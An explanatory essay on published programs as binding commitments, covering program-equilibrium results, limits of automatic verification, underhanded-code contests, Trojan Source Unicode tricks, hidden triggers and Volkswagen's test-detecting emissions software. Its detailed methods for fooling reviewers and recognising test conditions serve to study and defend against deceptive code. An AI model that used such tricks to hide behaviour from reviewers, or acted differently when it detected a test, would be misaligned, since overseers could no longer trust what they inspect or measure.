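# Deceptive source code in binding commitments: how a published program can hide a way out, and how well readers can check

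## How can a published program work as a promise?

A commitment is a promise whose maker has arranged to be unable to break it, or to lose something by breaking it. People and firms make commitments all the time, and many are conditional. A shop that advertises that it will match any competitor's price has bound itself to a response before it knows what the competitor will do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives price-matching clauses and legal contracts as working examples. Under a contract, each party's promise to honour the deal depends on the other's promise to do the same.

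A computer program can also serve as a promise. The party making the promise, the author, writes a program that will carry it out, gives the program control of the money or the decision, and publishes the source code so that the other side can see what will happen. A commitment program is a published program meant to carry out a promise without further choice by its author. The reader is the counterparty who inspects the program and decides whether to rely on it.

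An author who may want a way out later has a reason to publish a decoy, which is a program that looks like a commitment program but leaves its author free to break the promise. Whether readers can spot a decoy is mostly a question about computer security. But the first question is why publishing code should bind anyone at all, and that belongs to game theory.

### Programs that read each other

The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are the traditional ones, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, where AI models wrote the programs. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

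| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because if one player promises to cooperate and the other believes it, the first does best by breaking the promise and collecting 5.

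In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it outputs an action. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The programs in his model contain no loops, so they always halt.

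A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, where no player gains by submitting a different one. With two players, U₁(p₁, p₂) is the first player's expected payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂. The pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every program p₁ the first player could submit, and the matching condition holds for the second player.

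Here is the program with which Tennenholtz obtained cooperation:

```
if the other program's text == my own text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs take the first branch and cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits something else, the texts differ and the unchanged program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. Switching can't earn the payoff of 5, because that requires defecting against a program that cooperates, and this program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates in return.

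Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to earlier work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. Tennenholtz contributed the equilibrium concept and a much more general theorem. In any game, programs that compare texts and punish a mismatch can sustain any expected payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

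The copy-matching program is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if one player adds a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores), the two programs defect against each other. They also defect if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Two players who both want to cooperate and had the same idea can still end up with 1 each because their code isn't identical. A list of approved texts would partly fix this, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to do all the reasoning about who deserves to be on the list before the game starts.

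The fragility of copy-matching does give some protection against deceptive code. A player who relies on copy-matching cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to their own, so they never need to understand a stranger's program, and a deceptive program fails the comparison like any other different text. If players want to cooperate with programs that look different from theirs, the test has to depend on what the other program does, which gives people a reason to write code that misleads readers about what it does.

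### Replacing the copy with a proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that runs such a test. Its name is DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DupocBot(k), given the other program's text:
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one proves "the other program cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        cooperate
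    else:
        defect
```

A proof here is a string of symbols in a formal language, and a mechanical checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The search goes through all strings in alphabetical order and tests each one with the checker. It always ends because k limits the length of the strings.

DupocBot never receives the payoff of 0. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the other program does cooperate. This holds against every opponent, including one written by someone trying to cheat.

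When DupocBot meets DupocBot, both programs cooperate for large enough k. This outcome is harder to see, because each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a line of code for going first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

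The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which Critch had extended to proofs of limited length. It covers statements that would be self-fulfilling, in the sense that a proof of the statement would make it true. "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would trigger the cooperation. Löb's theorem tells us that if the proof system can establish that a statement is self-fulfilling in this way, then the system can prove the statement outright. Leaving out the bookkeeping about proof lengths, the argument runs as follows:

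1. Construct a sentence Ψ that reads "if this sentence has a proof, the two programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can verify that fact, and combining it with Ψ itself yields a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. By the programs' own code, a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.
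4. The last sentence is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.

The pair is also a program equilibrium, in which both players get 3. A player who switches to a program that defects against DupocBot gets 1, because DupocBot defects too, and no switch can yield 5. Unlike copy-matching, the arrangement still works when the programs differ in comments, variable names or even programming language.

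What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Critch and colleagues also define DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It is roughly in the position of a reader who signs after looking a program over and finding nothing wrong. Suppose CupodBot has a limit of 10 characters and meets a program that always defects. No proof of the defection fits into 10 characters, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) recently settled what happens when the two bots meet with the same limit. Its computer-checked proof shows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit is.

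Because DupocBot is cautious, it also defects against programs that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled for a short proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. They prefer programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that automated program analysis was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of this kind that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

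### What these results take for granted

All of these results assume, as part of the game's set-up, that the text the other side reads is the program that acts, and that the reader (a person or another program) interprets it correctly.

In Tennenholtz's game, the shared computer ensures the first half, since it runs the same files that it compares. Critch and colleagues state that their results hold when each side has "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures", and in their code every program carries a valid copy of its own source. No player in these models can hand over one text and run another. For the second half, DupocBot needs a proof system that correctly describes what each line of the other program will do when it runs.

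Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about partial transparency, where each program gets only limited information about the other. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit and every action the player might want to take, there is a substitute program that takes that action and that the opponent cannot distinguish from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither picks a program at random, then the equilibrium outcomes of the program game are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The opponent's program can respond only to what it observes, and the substitution changes nothing that it observes, so the player can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation.

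If every author could always produce a perfect decoy, publishing code would achieve nothing, and the players would again get 1 each. Actual readers catch some decoys and miss others.

### A deposit in ten lines

For example, a firm can use a published program to back a promise to its neighbour that it will keep a plant shut until day 30. The firm, as the program's author, locks a deposit of 100 units in it. If an independent monitor reports a breach before day 30, the program pays the deposit to the neighbour, who is the program's reader. Otherwise, it returns the deposit to the firm.

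```
hold 100 units from AUTHOR
settled = false
when a message arrives:
    if settled: ignore the message
    else if day < 30 and sender == MONITOR and text == "breach":
        send 100 units to READER
        settled = true
    else if day >= 30:
        send 100 units to AUTHOR
        settled = true
```

The variable `settled` stops the program from paying twice. The program acts only when a message arrives, so the author has to send one on or after day 30 to get the money back. Such a deposit could run as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Cooper and colleagues mention that games between programs can model smart contracts.

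The deposit does not keep the plant shut. It makes reopening the plant cost 100 units, so at best it deters an author who would gain less than that from reopening. Even this much requires several links to hold between the text and the kept promise:

1. The text means what it seems to mean. `MONITOR` has to stand for the monitor, and not for an account that the author controls. Underhanded code is source code written to look harmless to a reviewer while doing something else, and it attacks this link.
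2. The program contains no hidden trigger and no escape hatch. A hidden trigger is a condition, unnoticed by readers, under which the program stops keeping the promise, such as an extra clause that discards any message sent on day 17. An escape hatch is a power left to the author to stop, change or replace the program after others rely on it. It may be in plain view, and readers may even welcome it as a way to fix bugs.
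3. The program that runs is the one the reader read. Computers do not run source text directly; a compiler first translates it into machine instructions, and a corrupted compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source.
4. The inputs are true. The program has no way to look at the plant. It depends on an oracle, meaning a source of outside facts, which here is the monitor's message. If the author bribes the monitor, flawless code returns the money to a firm that broke its word.
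5. The specification captures the promise. A specification is the formal statement of what a program must do. The promise was to keep the plant shut until day 30, but the ten lines punish only breaches that the monitor *reports* before day 30. If the plant reopens on day 29 and the monitor's report arrives on day 30, the author loses nothing. Worse, the late report is itself a message on day 30, so it triggers the refund.

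One broken link is enough to free the author, and a reader who has checked four of them carefully may have gained very little.

The game theory above is simple partly because its setup guarantees two of these links. In the program version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only input is the other program's text and the promised act is the program's output, so there is no monitor to bribe and no gap between the promise and its formal statement. Tennenholtz notes that the shared computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select. Something outside the program may still have to turn the output "cooperate" into actual cooperation. The deposit program avoids that problem by holding the money itself, but it needs a monitor.

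### Why no machine can check every program

For the first two links, no automatic checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it keeps the promise. This follows from a theorem that the logician Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a property concerns what programs do (as opposed to how their text looks), and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary program has it.

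The deposit illustrates why. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If we ignore the deadline for now, then for any program H we can write a variant of the deposit that runs H first and then follows the ten lines. This variant pays the reader after a reported breach if H stops, and never pays anyone if H runs forever. A perfect checker for "pays the reader after a reported breach" would therefore also determine, for every H, whether H stops, which Turing proved impossible.

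A dishonest author could use the same construction. A program holding a deposit with no end date might search in the background for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers, and refund the author if it finds one. To know whether the promise is safe, the reader would have to settle the conjecture. A sensible reader would refuse to rely on such a program, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that gives the right answer for *every* program. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes the same caution.

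Readers still have several ways to check a program. One is to use a checker that sometimes fails to reach a verdict. DupocBot contains such a checker and defects if the search runs out without a proof, so it rejects some honest programs but never accepts a dishonest one. Another is to check the program's text rather than its behavior. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, and a machine can check those. A reader can also replace the original question with a stricter one that can be checked. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know whether a program's output depends on certain private random numbers, which the theorem makes undecidable in general, so they check whether the program accesses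 those numbers at all while it runs.

The theorem's limit would remain even if every program were required to halt. Rice showed that it also applies to functions that always return an answer, and pointed out that it extends even to the primitive recursive functions, a much narrower class that programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin.

But none of this need matter for a particular short program. The deposit has no loops, so a reader can check it case by case. Once `settled` is true, no money moves. Before day 30, the money moves only if the monitor reports a breach, and then it goes to the reader. From day 30 on, the next message returns the money to the author if it is still there. So no message that the author sends before day 30 can release the money, provided that the author cannot send messages as the monitor. An author who wants people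 to believe a promise can choose a program for which a complete argument like this one is short.

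## How can code that reads as honest do something else?

The argument that the deposit program is safe holds only if the reader has understood all ten lines correctly. Underhanded code is short, tidy code written so that a reviewer who checks every line will still misread one and find nothing wrong.

Obfuscated code differs from code that reads as honest, because anyone can see that it is hard to follow. A reviewer can refuse to trust a program simply because it is unreadable. Wheeler (2020) left obfuscated code out of *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a survey of the field for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit research organisation.

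Someone who writes an underhanded program also needs an excuse. In *Faking Fissile Material*, the programmer Åkesson (2016) describes the aim as code that would pass a review, secretly does harm, and lets its author explain the harm as a bug. This excuse is useful to someone who makes a commitment but wants a way out. The author can apologise and fix the flaw if a reader finds it early, and can still deny having cheated if it is found only after the promise has failed.

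In 2003 an attacker tried to plant underhanded code in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the language C, `user == 0` checks whether the current user is number 0, the administrator, while `user = 0` makes the current user the administrator. The attacker wrote the second form, which is one character shorter, where a reviewer would expect the first. Experienced developers noticed it, according to *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023).

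### The contests

Most public examples come from competitions. The earliest that Wheeler found is the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn started in October 2004, a few weeks before a US presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) gave the electronic-voting scandals of the time as one inspiration. Each entry had to read a string of letters and count K as a vote for Kerry, B for Bush and N for Nader, while secretly favouring one candidate.

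*The Obfuscated V contest* also let entrants write a version with a hidden trigger. The program had to count correctly when the organisers ran it on 1 November, and cheat on 2 November, election day. Testing such a program in advance would not reveal the cheating. Scott Craver's entry set a variable named `l`, the lowercase letter, to 104 on election day. It then multiplied Bush's count by `l`, which a reader would take for a harmless multiplication by 1.

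Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, went on to found the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Its tasks included shaving money off financial transactions and leaking information to an eavesdropper. The contest's *The 2015 Challenge* (2015) gave more points to short, readable programs, to bugs that an author could plausibly deny, and to errors that still looked innocent in an editor that colours code by type. A bug that relied on readers mistaking an `l` for a 1 counted as much as a deep technical trick.

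The Underhanded Solidity Contest brought this kind of deceptive coding to smart contracts, which strangers may read before putting money into them. Solidity is the main language for writing contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Nick Johnson organised the first contest in 2017, and Solidity's developers revived it in 2020. In the rules for a later round, Solidity (2024) asked for short entries because it is easy to hide a flaw in complex, badly written code.

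### A disarmament check with two sizes of number

For the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material, such as plutonium. A detector can measure the gamma rays from the object and produce a spectrum, a list of counts for different energies, whose peaks identify the material. But the full spectrum would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a program that compares it with a trusted reference and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no".

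Contestants had to write the comparison so that it was accurate in general but returned "yes" for a fake under conditions the host country could arrange. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries, of which Linus Åkesson's won.

Åkesson's program has 66 lines. It checks that the object gives off enough radiation, smooths the spectrum to bring out the peaks, and calculates how well the peaks match those of the reference. The trick needs only these lines from two of its files, shown here in shortened form:

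```
/* match.h, which match.c includes */
typedef double float_t;   /* Desired precision for floating-point vectors */

/* spectral_contrast.c, which does not include match.h */
#include <math.h>         /* for the square root */
double spectral_contrast(float_t *a, float_t *b, int length)
    /* scales both spectra and returns how well they match */
```

The second line defines `float_t` as another name for `double`, a number that takes up 8 bytes of memory. The file `match.c` includes this definition, so it stores each spectrum as a list of 8-byte numbers and passes the list to `spectral_contrast`. The file that contains `spectral_contrast` instead includes `math.h`, a standard file that comes with C and has its own definition of `float_t`, which on most machines is a 4-byte number. C compiles each file separately, and neither file contains both definitions, so no error appears.

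As a result, the comparison treats every 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. Åkesson explains two consequences, the first being that the function ignores half of the spectrum. If a spectrum has 1,000 entries, the function processes 1,000 4-byte numbers, which cover only the first 500 entries.

The second consequence is that the heights of the peaks barely affect the comparison, which depends mostly on where the peaks are in the left half of the spectrum. The counts are whole numbers, and when a count is below about a million, one half of its 8 bytes contains only zeros. The other half, read as a 4-byte number, is roughly proportional to the eighth root of the original. A count of 10 becomes about 2.56 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.48, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

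The host country can cheat by leaving a little fissile material in the fake and adding another radioactive substance whose peaks fall in the right half. The extra substance gets the fake past the check on total radiation, and the comparison then ignores it. Åkesson tried this on 1,000 artificial materials, each paired with a forgery that contained 10% of the material and 90% of something else. A large share of these crude forgeries failed, but the host country needs only one that works and can pick the best.

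The program appears to compare two whole spectra, but it compares distorted versions of their left halves, so the inspectors record a success even though the promise to destroy real warheads has been broken. Craver's judges noted that someone who misses the confusion over `float_t` will see nothing else suspicious in the code. The programmer can also easily deny having planted the flaw, since forgetting to include a file is a common mistake. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, no standards existed at the time for writing or reviewing such software.

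### A month's notice that the author can skip

The 2020 Solidity contest was about upgrade mechanisms, which provide a way out of a commitment by allowing a contract's code to be replaced. The next section explains how they work. Authors often add a delay so that users who dislike the new code can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

Robert Forster's winning entry promises a delay of one month. The owner proposes new code, and the contract stores the month and day on which the code will take effect. With the surrounding comments left out and the names simplified, the decisive line has two versions:

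```
on the screen:      setUpgradeDate(day, month)
to the compiler:    setUpgradeDate(month, day)
```

A compiler processes characters in the order the file stores them, but the screen may show the same characters in a different order. This is because Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, has to handle Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left. Unicode includes invisible characters that switch the direction of the text after them. If a file contains "switch to right-to-left, a, b, c, end of switch", the screen shows "c b a".

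Solidity allowed these characters in comments but not in code. A comment starts with `/*` and ends with `*/`, the same two symbols reversed, so it still looks like a comment when the text direction changes. Forster extended the change of direction from a comment into the code beside it, which swapped the positions of day and month on the screen.

For example, suppose the owner proposes new code on 3 October. The month's notice should end on 3 November, but the swap makes the contract store day 11 of month 3, or 11 March. If the contract compares only months and days, it would treat that date as already past, and the owner could install the new code at once.

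The reader believes there will be a month in which to leave, but that promise fails. In the announcement by Solidity (2020), the judge Chris Reitwiessner found only one thing about the entry suspicious, which was that it stores the date as a month and a day instead of the usual single timestamp. A reader who selects part of the line with the cursor can also see the text change direction.

### Consent that the author can switch on

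Jaime Iglesias came second in the same contest with a contract that involves an administrator and an owner. The administrator can replace the contract's code, but only after the owner has agreed. The contract records that agreement in a variable named `_optIn`, which starts as false. The administrator is the one who promises to change nothing without the owner's consent, and also the one who wants a way out of that promise.

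A contract keeps its data in numbered storage slots. Upgradeable contracts need a few slots that nothing else will ever use, and Ethereum's *ERC-1967* is a standard for choosing them. The usual method is to take a descriptive name and compute its hash, a very large number that looks random but that anyone can recompute from the name. Iglesias's code appears to do this:

```
// keccak-256 hash of "eip1967.proxy.optIn", minus 1
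OPT_IN_SLOT = 0x7b191067...b2aff82a
```

The comment is false. The number is the slot that holds the token balance of an address known to the administrator. The contract treats a zero in that slot as "no consent" and any other number as "consent". The administrator can therefore make `_optIn` true by sending tokens to the address, and then install the new code. Moving the tokens out makes `_optIn` false again, which closes the back door.

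Here the reader believes that consent has its own storage slot, which only the owner's decision can change. Every instruction in the program does what it appears to do. The deception lies in a comment and a 64-digit number, and nobody can check a hash by eye, though a computer can do so instantly. The standard upgradeable contract from OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes widely used contract code, includes a line that recomputes the hash for one of its slots and stops if the number is wrong, as the copy on Celo Explorer's *Address Details* page shows. A reader could insist on a similar line for every such constant.

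### What the reader gets wrong

Wheeler went through the public contests and found that many entries relied on a small number of tricks, often the same mistakes that programmers make by accident. The survey describes them mainly by language feature. They can also be sorted by what the reader wrongly believes:

| The reader believes that | What defeats the belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| each character is what it looks like | the letter `l` for the digit 1, or `O` for 0 | Craver's vote counter |
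| a familiar name has its usual meaning | a new definition of a standard name | Travis Fisher's vote counter, where a test for blank ballots becomes a test for the letter K |
| a value has the same type everywhere | two parts of a program that interpret the same bytes differently | Åkesson's warhead check |
| comments have no effect on what runs | code that looks like a comment, or a comment that rearranges code | Forster's upgrade delay |
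| each variable has its own storage | a write to one variable that changes another | Iglesias's consent slot |
| the language and its library behave as expected | a rule that few programmers think about | Tynan Richards's fee delay, described below |

Readers who know several programming languages can mistake working code for a comment. Wheeler describes a piece of underhanded Python that depends on the symbol `//`, which starts a comment in many other languages but not in Python. Wheeler missed the trick at first, even after loading the code into an editor that coloured comments differently.

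About a third of the 2015 Underhanded C entries exploited a rule about arithmetic. Some calculations, such as 0 divided by 0, have no answer, and the computer records the result as NaN, for "not a number". If a program then asks whether NaN is smaller than some threshold, the answer is always "no". Here is a typical last line:

```
return (score < threshold ? 0 : 1);
```

This code rejects low scores and accepts high ones, as a reader would expect, but it also accepts NaN. Philipp Klenze's entry produced a NaN through an ordinary statistical formula whenever any count in the spectrum reached about 1,700. The host country could cause that with an X-ray device inside the fake. Most entries of this kind did less well, because C programmers are wary of any division that lacks a check for zero. Michael Dunphy included such a check but left out one `&`, so the function set only its own copy of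 the error flag.

Ghislain Lemaur's entry combined this rule with a false belief about storage. Its logging code can write two bytes too many, and the extra bytes land in a neighbouring variable that holds the exponent 2.0. This makes the exponent very slightly larger than 2, although the log still prints it as 2.0. Raising a negative number to that power gives NaN, and the fake warhead passes. The host country only has to give the log file an owner with a five-digit user number to trigger this.

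The 2022 Solidity winner is the hardest case for anyone who relies on reading. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) gives the judges' account of Tynan Richards's entry, an exchange where users pool their tokens for trading. The administrator is supposed to give seven days' notice before raising the fee, so that users can leave first. In one statement of the contract, the call on the left settles the fees due under the old rate, and the call on the right sets the new rate. Solidity runs the calls in this kind of statement from right to left, although programmers expect them to run from left to right. The new rate applies before the contract has settled the old fees and before the seven-day wait is in force. The contract sets no upper limit on the fee, so the administrator can take everything in the pool.

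None of the judges found this without Richards's written explanation, although they all knew that every entry contained a trick. They said that a good test, or a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs), would definitely have found it. The contests show how good a deception can be, since the organisers single out the best entries. A later section covers experiments on how often reviewers catch planted flaws in general.

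### Trojan Source and the response to it

Specialists already knew about the reversed-text trick in Forster's entry. Researchers had demonstrated it at a security conference in 2019 and then added a warning for it to Slither, a tool that checks Solidity code, according to Packet Storm's *Ethereum Smart Contracts Exploitation Using Right To Left Override Character*. After the contest, Solidity (2020) also changed the compiler so that from version 0.7.6, released that December, it rejected comments and strings in which a change of text direction had no matching end.

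Boucher and Anderson showed that the problem went far beyond Solidity by building working attacks, which they named Trojan Source, in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python, JavaScript and Rust. In their Python example, a function is supposed to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word `return` appears on the screen inside the comment that describes the function, but in the file it comes just after the comment. It therefore runs and ends the function before the subtraction, so Alice still has 100. In another version, a security check that looks like code is really part of a comment and never runs.

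They also tested letters that look alike. A program can contain two functions that both seem to be called `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages.

Before Boucher and Anderson reported the problem, only Solidity's compiler had any protection against the direction characters, and that protection was incomplete. It rejected two families of them, overrides and embeddings, but accepted a third, isolates, which can produce the same effect. Boucher and Anderson recommend that compilers reject comments and strings containing a direction character of any family without its matching end character. This rule would still let programmers write comments in Hebrew or Arabic.

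In 2021 the researchers warned 19 companies and organisations and gave them 99 days to respond before publication. Nine committed to a fix. The Rust compiler now treats the characters as an error, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, warns about them by default. GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and the editor Visual Studio Code now make them visible. The Java team considered this a problem for editors to solve, so readers of Java code depend on whichever program displays it.

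At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub also searched more than a billion public code changes from 2021 for unterminated direction characters. The search returned 7,444 results, of which 98.8% were harmless. The rest included test code for Slither and some deliberately scrambled JavaScript. The search didn't cover private code, but the technique seems to have been very rare in public code before Boucher and Anderson publicised it.

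### How much simple checks catch

Wheeler also tested some defences on 40 programs from the Obfuscated V Contest. Even the first step, finding the malicious lines, was difficult, even though Wheeler already knew that each program cheated and had the organiser's one-sentence explanation of how. For four of the published entries, that explanation was wrong or misleading, or the file did not contain the attack.

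The programs had a lot in common. Nine misused `#define`, a C feature that replaces one piece of text with another before compilation. Seven confused letters with digits, five read or wrote outside a variable's memory, two hid code in a comment, and two confused `=` with `==`. Together these account for 25 of the 40. Wheeler then picked five countermeasures:

- run the program with Address Sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program uses memory outside the proper bounds
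- allow `#define` only where nothing else will do
- forbid names that a reader could confuse with a number, such as `l` and `O`
- use an editor that colours comments, and reformat the code so that no comment ends in the middle of a line
- switch on a long list of GCC's warnings

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Caught by at least one countermeasure | 30 |
| Missed only because of a bug in GCC | 1 |
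| Not caught, but suspicious to a human reviewer in Wheeler's judgement | 6 |
| Not caught and not suspicious | 3 |

One of the last three programs should have accepted both `n` and `N` as a vote for Nader, but it tested for `n` twice. Wheeler points out that a compiler could easily warn about a repeated test, and proposes similar fixes for the other two programs.

Wheeler concludes that countering underhanded code is "by no means an impossible task", partly because the attacker's job is also hard. The code has to do one specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. Defences don't have to be perfect either, because they can deter attackers by making discovery likely enough. Wheeler suggests keeping some defences secret so that attackers can't prepare for them all.

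The figure of 30 out of 40 needs some caution because Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the programs. Wheeler acknowledges that this could seem unfair, but replies that the aim was only to show that simple measures often work. Some of the results are also predictions, since Wheeler did not run Address Sanitizer on every program and judged by hand what a tool that detects confusing names would find.

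A bigger limitation is that the contestants wrote their programs in 2004 to fool human judges, and did not know which countermeasures Wheeler would apply 16 years later. Someone writing a decoy may well know which ones to expect. GCC and Address Sanitizer are free, so the writer can run both and revise the program until neither reports a problem. If decoys are prepared this way, the miss rate (the probability that a decoy passes a check as honest) could be much higher than in Wheeler's test, which can't be used to estimate the difference.

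The later contest winners give some idea of how well Wheeler's approach works against new tricks. Besides the five countermeasures in the test, the survey lists nine more, including switching to languages with fewer traps, which a later section covers, and allowing only a limited set of characters in source files. Wheeler published the advice about characters in April 2020, and it would have stopped Forster's entry six months later. The list also recommends thorough testing and fuzzing, which the 2022 judges thought would have exposed Richards's fee delay. Iglesias's entry would probably have survived these measures, because it contains no odd characters or dangerous constructs, and a test would reveal the problem only if it sent tokens to the one address that the administrator had in mind.

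## How can a program keep its promise only until its author wants out?

A decoy can keep its promise in every test and in ordinary use, then break it on the one occasion that matters to its author. The author can build in a hidden trigger, which makes the program break the promise automatically, or an escape hatch, which lets the author make it do so manually.

### Why tests miss a trigger

If a trigger depends on the date, tests run on any other day will miss it. The election-day trigger in the Obfuscated V Contest and the day-17 clause in the deposit program both work this way. A trigger can also depend on a count. If a program ignores every message after the fiftieth, a tester who sends 49 will find nothing wrong.

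If a trigger fires in a fraction p of possible situations, a tester who tries n of them at random has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing it every time. A hundred random tests have about a 3% chance of missing a trigger that fires one day in 30, but a million tests have a 99.9% chance of missing one that fires in one situation in a billion.

A tester who suspects the trigger is a date can do much better by setting the clock forward and trying all 30 days. But if the author makes the trigger depend on both a date and a 64-bit number in the message, a tester making a million attempts a second would need more than half a million years to try every number. A reader who has the source code can look for the clause instead. A later section covers how often reviewers find such clauses, including an experiment with triggers that students planted in voting software.

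More tests are no help at all if the trigger is a sign that a test is under way.

### The car that recognised its test

Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, on a device that holds the car still while its wheels turn, as a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is public so that independent parties can repeat the test fairly. This also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of doing so. Outside the test, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

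In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, explained how the software worked. They studied the program in the engine's control computer, together with technical documents that car enthusiasts had passed around online. Leaving out some details, the test detector did this:

```
when the engine starts:
    testing = (temperatures and air pressure are within set limits)
while the car is running:
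    t = time since the car first exceeded a set speed
    d = distance driven
    for each stored test schedule:
        if d is too small or too large for that schedule at time t:
            rule out that schedule for good
    if every schedule is ruled out:
        testing = false
```

The starting limits were so wide that almost any car met them, so the program treated every trip as a test until something ruled that out. Mistaking a road trip for a test did Volkswagen little harm, because the car just ran clean for a while, but mistaking a test for a road trip would have exposed the cheating. General Motors had used the same logic in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be under test.

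When `testing` became false, the computer changed the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas it fed back into the engine. Feeding back more gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

Volkswagen improved the detector over the years. The earliest versions checked only conditions such as the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator. A version from May 2007 added comparisons with test schedules, and later versions stored up to ten schedules. Some of the later schedules were so loose that ordinary driving might have matched them, so Volkswagen added a steering check for these. Drivers don't steer during a test on rollers, so the software ruled out the schedule if the steering wheel was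 turned by more than 20 degrees for a second. Contag and colleagues found this check in software dated December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating.

Bosch, which made the control computer, appears to have written all the code. Volkswagen supplied the numbers, including the curves that described each test schedule. The general routine compared a distance with two limits, and only someone who plotted the limits beside the official tests would see what they were for. Bosch's documentation gave the result a misleading name, the "customer-specific acoustic condition", and the diagram that defines it is on page 3,102 of 8,771. Publishing that document would have disclosed the trigger without making anyone likely to notice it.

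Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could use a tool to search for code that compares time and distance with a pair of curves. The tool took less than two minutes on average for each copy of the software. It flagged 406 of the 924 copies it managed to analyse, and 333 of those had at least one schedule switched on. It would not have caught the Fiat 500X, whose software the team examined by hand. That car's computer used only elapsed time, cleaning the nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes, which is about as long as a standard test.

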